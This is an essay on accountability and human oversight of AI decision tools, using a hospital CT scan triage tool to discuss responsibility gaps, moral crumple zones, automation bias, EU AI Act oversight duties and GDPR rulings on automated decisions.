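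Blame, the duty to explain and the duty to compensate can fall on different people. Suppose a hospital stops having radiologists read the head scans that its CT tool has cleared, and the tool misses a bleed. It would be unfair to blame the radiologist on duty, who never saw the scan. The managers who chose this arrangement owe the patient an explanation, even if they chose sensibly. The vendor may have to pay compensation. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The patient does have to show that the tool was defective, and one missed bleed may not be enough, because nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be perfect.

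Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi argue in *Better together* (2025) that human oversight makes it easier to assign liability, since an AI system has no legal personality and so can't be liable itself. A named overseer gives a court someone to examine, but that person may have had very little control over the outcome.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines could do harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have known what the machine would do and acted differently. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them can predict or control its behaviour, so it would be unjust to blame them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas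 of responsibility can't close.

This argument works better for single errors than for error rates. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and 1,000 of them have a bleed. The CT tool misses 5% of the bleeds, or 50. Radiologists who read every scan catch 80% of those, so about ten patients a year go home with a bleed that nobody found. No one can say in advance which patients they will be, but anyone with these figures can predict roughly how many there will be.

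If the managers decide that radiologists will no longer read cleared scans, the expected number of missed bleeds rises from 10 to 50. The extra 40 result from a choice by identifiable people, who are responsible for it even though they couldn't have predicted any particular miss. They may have had good reasons, such as faster treatment for other patients, but they should have to state those reasons.

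There could still be a gap in accountability if the error rate rose in a way nobody had reason to expect. Drift and updates are well-known risks, so a hospital that never looks for them can't claim that the rise was unforeseeable. The two linked hospital systems are a harder case, where one vendor's sensible recalibration makes another vendor's alarms worse. Perhaps nobody there did anything wrong, but a contract or a law could have made someone responsible for checking how the two systems work together.

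### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light made the operators think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated named the operators' actions as a major factor, although it also criticised their training, the design of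 the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Elish argues that the operators were blamed for a failure they could only partly control.

The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar legal outcome. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been watching a show, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

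A hospital could create a crumple zone by requiring a radiologist to sign every report while allowing only 30 seconds for each scan that the CT tool has cleared. After a missed bleed, the signature makes the radiologist the obvious person to blame, and the patient's file doesn't record the pace of work. The EDPS says that adding a human to a decision shouldn't become a way to deflect accountability. A fair investigation would check whether the radiologist met the four conditions for effective oversight and find out who set the pace.

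### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that control over an autonomous system would have to meet for people to remain responsible for it. Their account grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons.

The tracking condition requires the system, including the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. A CT tool that moves a scan up the list because it probably shows a bleed is responding to a relevant reason, the patient's urgent need. If the tool also moves scans down because they came from an older scanner, it is responding to something irrelevant. The hospital as a whole fails the condition if it changes nothing when the tool's misses double.

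The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A safety officer who knows the tool's error rates and expects to answer for them would satisfy this condition, but a manager who bought the tool based on a sales presentation would not.

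Neither condition requires anyone to check every output, but a stop button doesn't satisfy them if nobody knows when to press it. The account is less helpful on questions of degree, such as how reliably the system must respond to the right reasons, or how much the responsible person must understand. Under this account, control is also fairly easy to lose. If an update changes where the tool makes mistakes, the safety officer's understanding may immediately become out of date, and then nobody meets the tracing condition until someone tests the new version.

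### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can judge an algorithm's accuracy, notice its biases and override it when they should. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The promise of a human reviewer also makes flawed or controversial algorithms easier to adopt. When one of them does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the problem.

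The claim about people's abilities is too general. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did very well with an AI system, and ratings of individual answers helped physicians who received bad advice. But Green's remedy doesn't depend on people always failing. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, running experiments if no evidence existed. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Under this rule, a hospital would have to test how many of a CT tool's mistakes its radiologists catch before relying on them to check the results.

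Laux sees much merit in this but points out that some benchmarks are easier to agree on than others. Everyone wants fewer deaths, but people disagree about what makes a set of hiring or welfare decisions fair, so a written justification could give an unwarranted impression of certainty.

More practically, an agency might respond to poor results by removing the reviewer and keeping the algorithm, which could leave affected people with no one to appeal to. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps failing assignments. A teacher who talks to the student may learn of a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or siblings who need care at home, and can then offer more time or a different kind of test. A marking system that has only the assignments can't take this into account.

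In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. After days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm's grades and used the teachers' assessments instead, but only because so many students were affected at once.

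Green's criticism applies mainly to routine review, where someone looks at every case and usually has no more information than the machine. An appeal concerns one case, and the person appealing can bring new facts. So an organisation could drop a routine review that does more harm than good and keep appeals. With the CT tool, any doctor or patient could then ask a radiologist to read a cleared scan. But people appeal only when they suspect a mistake, and a patient with a missed bleed may not suspect one until it is too late.

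### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux starts from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. For example, voters limit officials' terms, courts can overrule ministers, and no single body holds all the power. Laux applies this idea to overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives, and derives six principles.

Justification requires an organisation to show that its overseers are competent. Periodical mandates require organisations to replace outside auditors regularly, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client. Collective decisions guard against one person's bad motives and may cancel out individual biases. Limited competence means that no oversight body has unchecked power and that several bodies with similar technical skills can check one another. Justiciability and accountability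 give affected people a way to appeal or sue. Transparency covers the oversight itself, including whether overseers rely on AI and how well they do in tests.

Laux wrote these principles mainly for public institutions and admits they can conflict. A hospital that replaces its auditor every two years keeps its auditors independent but each time loses someone who has learned how the CT tool behaves.

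In one clear case of collective decision-making, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Both have to agree, so each has a veto. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get through, though the pair will also reject more true matches. Laux objects that two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments and suggests adding a third, but that would make sense for a majority vote, not for a rule that requires agreement. A bigger problem may be the exception in Article 14 for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match can do a great deal of harm. The rule doesn't apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

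### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The Act divides oversight between the provider, who develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

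For the CT tool, this means the vendor must enable the hospital's overseers to understand the tool's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot of room for argument about how much is enough.

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose calls for it.

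The word "support" in Article 26 could protect overseers from taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A hospital that allowed 30 seconds per scan would have trouble arguing that it had given its radiologists the necessary support. But Article 26 does not specify how much time is enough, so a court or regulator would have to decide.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment that postponed them, gives makers and users of medical devices such as the CT tool until August 2, 2028, eight months longer than makers and users of hiring systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore go on using an older CT tool for years without any duty under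 Article 26, although medical device law would still apply.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

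### From awareness of automation bias to testing for it

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this requirement as hard to meet and enforce. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but can't easily tell whether an overseer was aware of the bias when making a decision. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong result might have been swayed by automation bias or might have misread a difficult scan.

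Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty falls too heavily on providers. A provider can write the warning and design the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads and influences how tired they are and whether anyone resents an override. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and bad advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account.

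A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. In February 2026, VDE still expected a single standard, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). The European standards bodies have since split it up. The May draft of EN 18229-1, in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals only with logging. It covers events that may indicate a substantial modification, events that help deployers monitor a system, and, for remote biometric identification, records of the people who took part in the review.

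In August, the German standards institute DIN published a separate draft on human oversight, EN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on cases where it isn't technically possible for a person to intervene in real time. It also treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, which partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier.

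The public enquiry on the draft closed in Germany on October 7, 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards, which lets a draft skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The standards bodies then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Companies get guidance sooner, but weaknesses that commenters find may stay in the first edition.

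### Decisions that only look human

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

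The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rule. Courts and regulators have resisted this tactic. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on their rights against automated decisions.

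Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If the Court had agreed with SCHUFA, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny making the decision.

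A 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a customer who had failed a credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract. The Court said that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling prevents a company from using complexity as an excuse for giving no reasons, though it doesn't require anyone to explain every parameter of a model.

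The strictest ruling, in 2022, concerned the screening of airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court required staff to review each match individually. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because passengers might be unable to challenge a match if nobody could explain how the program had produced it. Opacity and change were therefore legal problems even when a human reviewed the matches. Corrêa and colleagues cite this case and SCHUFA as establishing a link between human intervention and fairness.

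The EDPS suggests that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the decision is automated and provide effective oversight. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. The AI Act leaves less scope for a token reviewer, because human involvement doesn't by itself stop a system from counting as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by Legal 500.

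### Do reviewers catch discrimination?

One purpose of oversight under the Act is to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers can protect this right in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated.

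In one study, professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. People who decided without AI showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still influenced them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

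These were experimental decisions, but there is reason to expect something similar in workplaces, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten women would, on average, see five recommended instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone would need to compare nearly 400 men with as many women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

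Detecting bias is therefore work for people who look across many cases. A company that leaves it to individual recruiters will probably learn very little, however conscientious they are. The people doing this work also need to know which applicants belong to which group, which privacy law has made difficult for characteristics such as ethnicity. The July 2026 amendment helps by letting deployers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

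### Does a promised reviewer earn too much trust?

Telling people that a human is involved seems to reassure them. In an online experiment in Japan on using AI to prepare nursing care plans, Naomi Aoki (2021) found that people's initial trust was higher when they were told that humans would remain in the decision loop. Participants had no evidence of how well those humans would catch mistakes, so the promise of oversight could raise trust just as much if the oversight were useless.

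The experiment measured first impressions of one public service, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether people end up trusting such systems too much. Someone who distrusts a good system might benefit from the reassurance. Still, the result gives organisations a reason to advertise a reviewer without paying for a competent one. Laux therefore wants them to disclose whether human involvement is real and to publish the results of tests on their overseers.

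### Duties that don't depend on checking everything

A hospital can justify the CT tool before using it by estimating how many bleeds would be missed with and without it, and with and without radiologists reading the scans it clears. The hospital should include in the justification the names of the people who accepted those estimates. This takes some staff time at the start, and again whenever the tool or its patients change enough to make the estimates doubtful.

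Logs are cheap to keep and let people reconstruct a decision that nobody watched. Six months of logs may not be enough, though. A breast screening programme would need at least two years of them to review the cancers that appeared between screenings.

Incident reports are less dependable than they seem, because a hospital can report only what it has noticed. A low number of reports is reassuring only if someone rereads the scans a tool has cleared or follows up the patients, since otherwise the tool could miss many bleeds and produce hardly any reports.

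Appeals require someone with the time to examine a case afresh and the authority to change the result. The people affected also need to know that AI was involved. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, help make decisions about them. The duty doesn't cover medical devices like the CT tool, though a hospital could still tell its patients.

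Whoever has the power to stop a system also needs a way to work without it. If the hospital has cut its radiology staff because the tool clears most scans, switching the tool off would leave patients waiting for hours, and the safety officer may hesitate for too long. The stop button is then what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Keeping enough radiologists to cover a suspension would reduce the savings that justified the tool.

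The law is least clear about the duty to prove that oversight works. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they do. The hospital could test its radiologists by taking the scans that the tool has cleared, mixing in 50 with known bleeds and others that experts have confirmed are clear, and publishing how many of each the radiologists judged correctly. If they found only 15 of the bleeds, the managers would have to explain why they still relied on the radiologists to catch the tool's mistakes.
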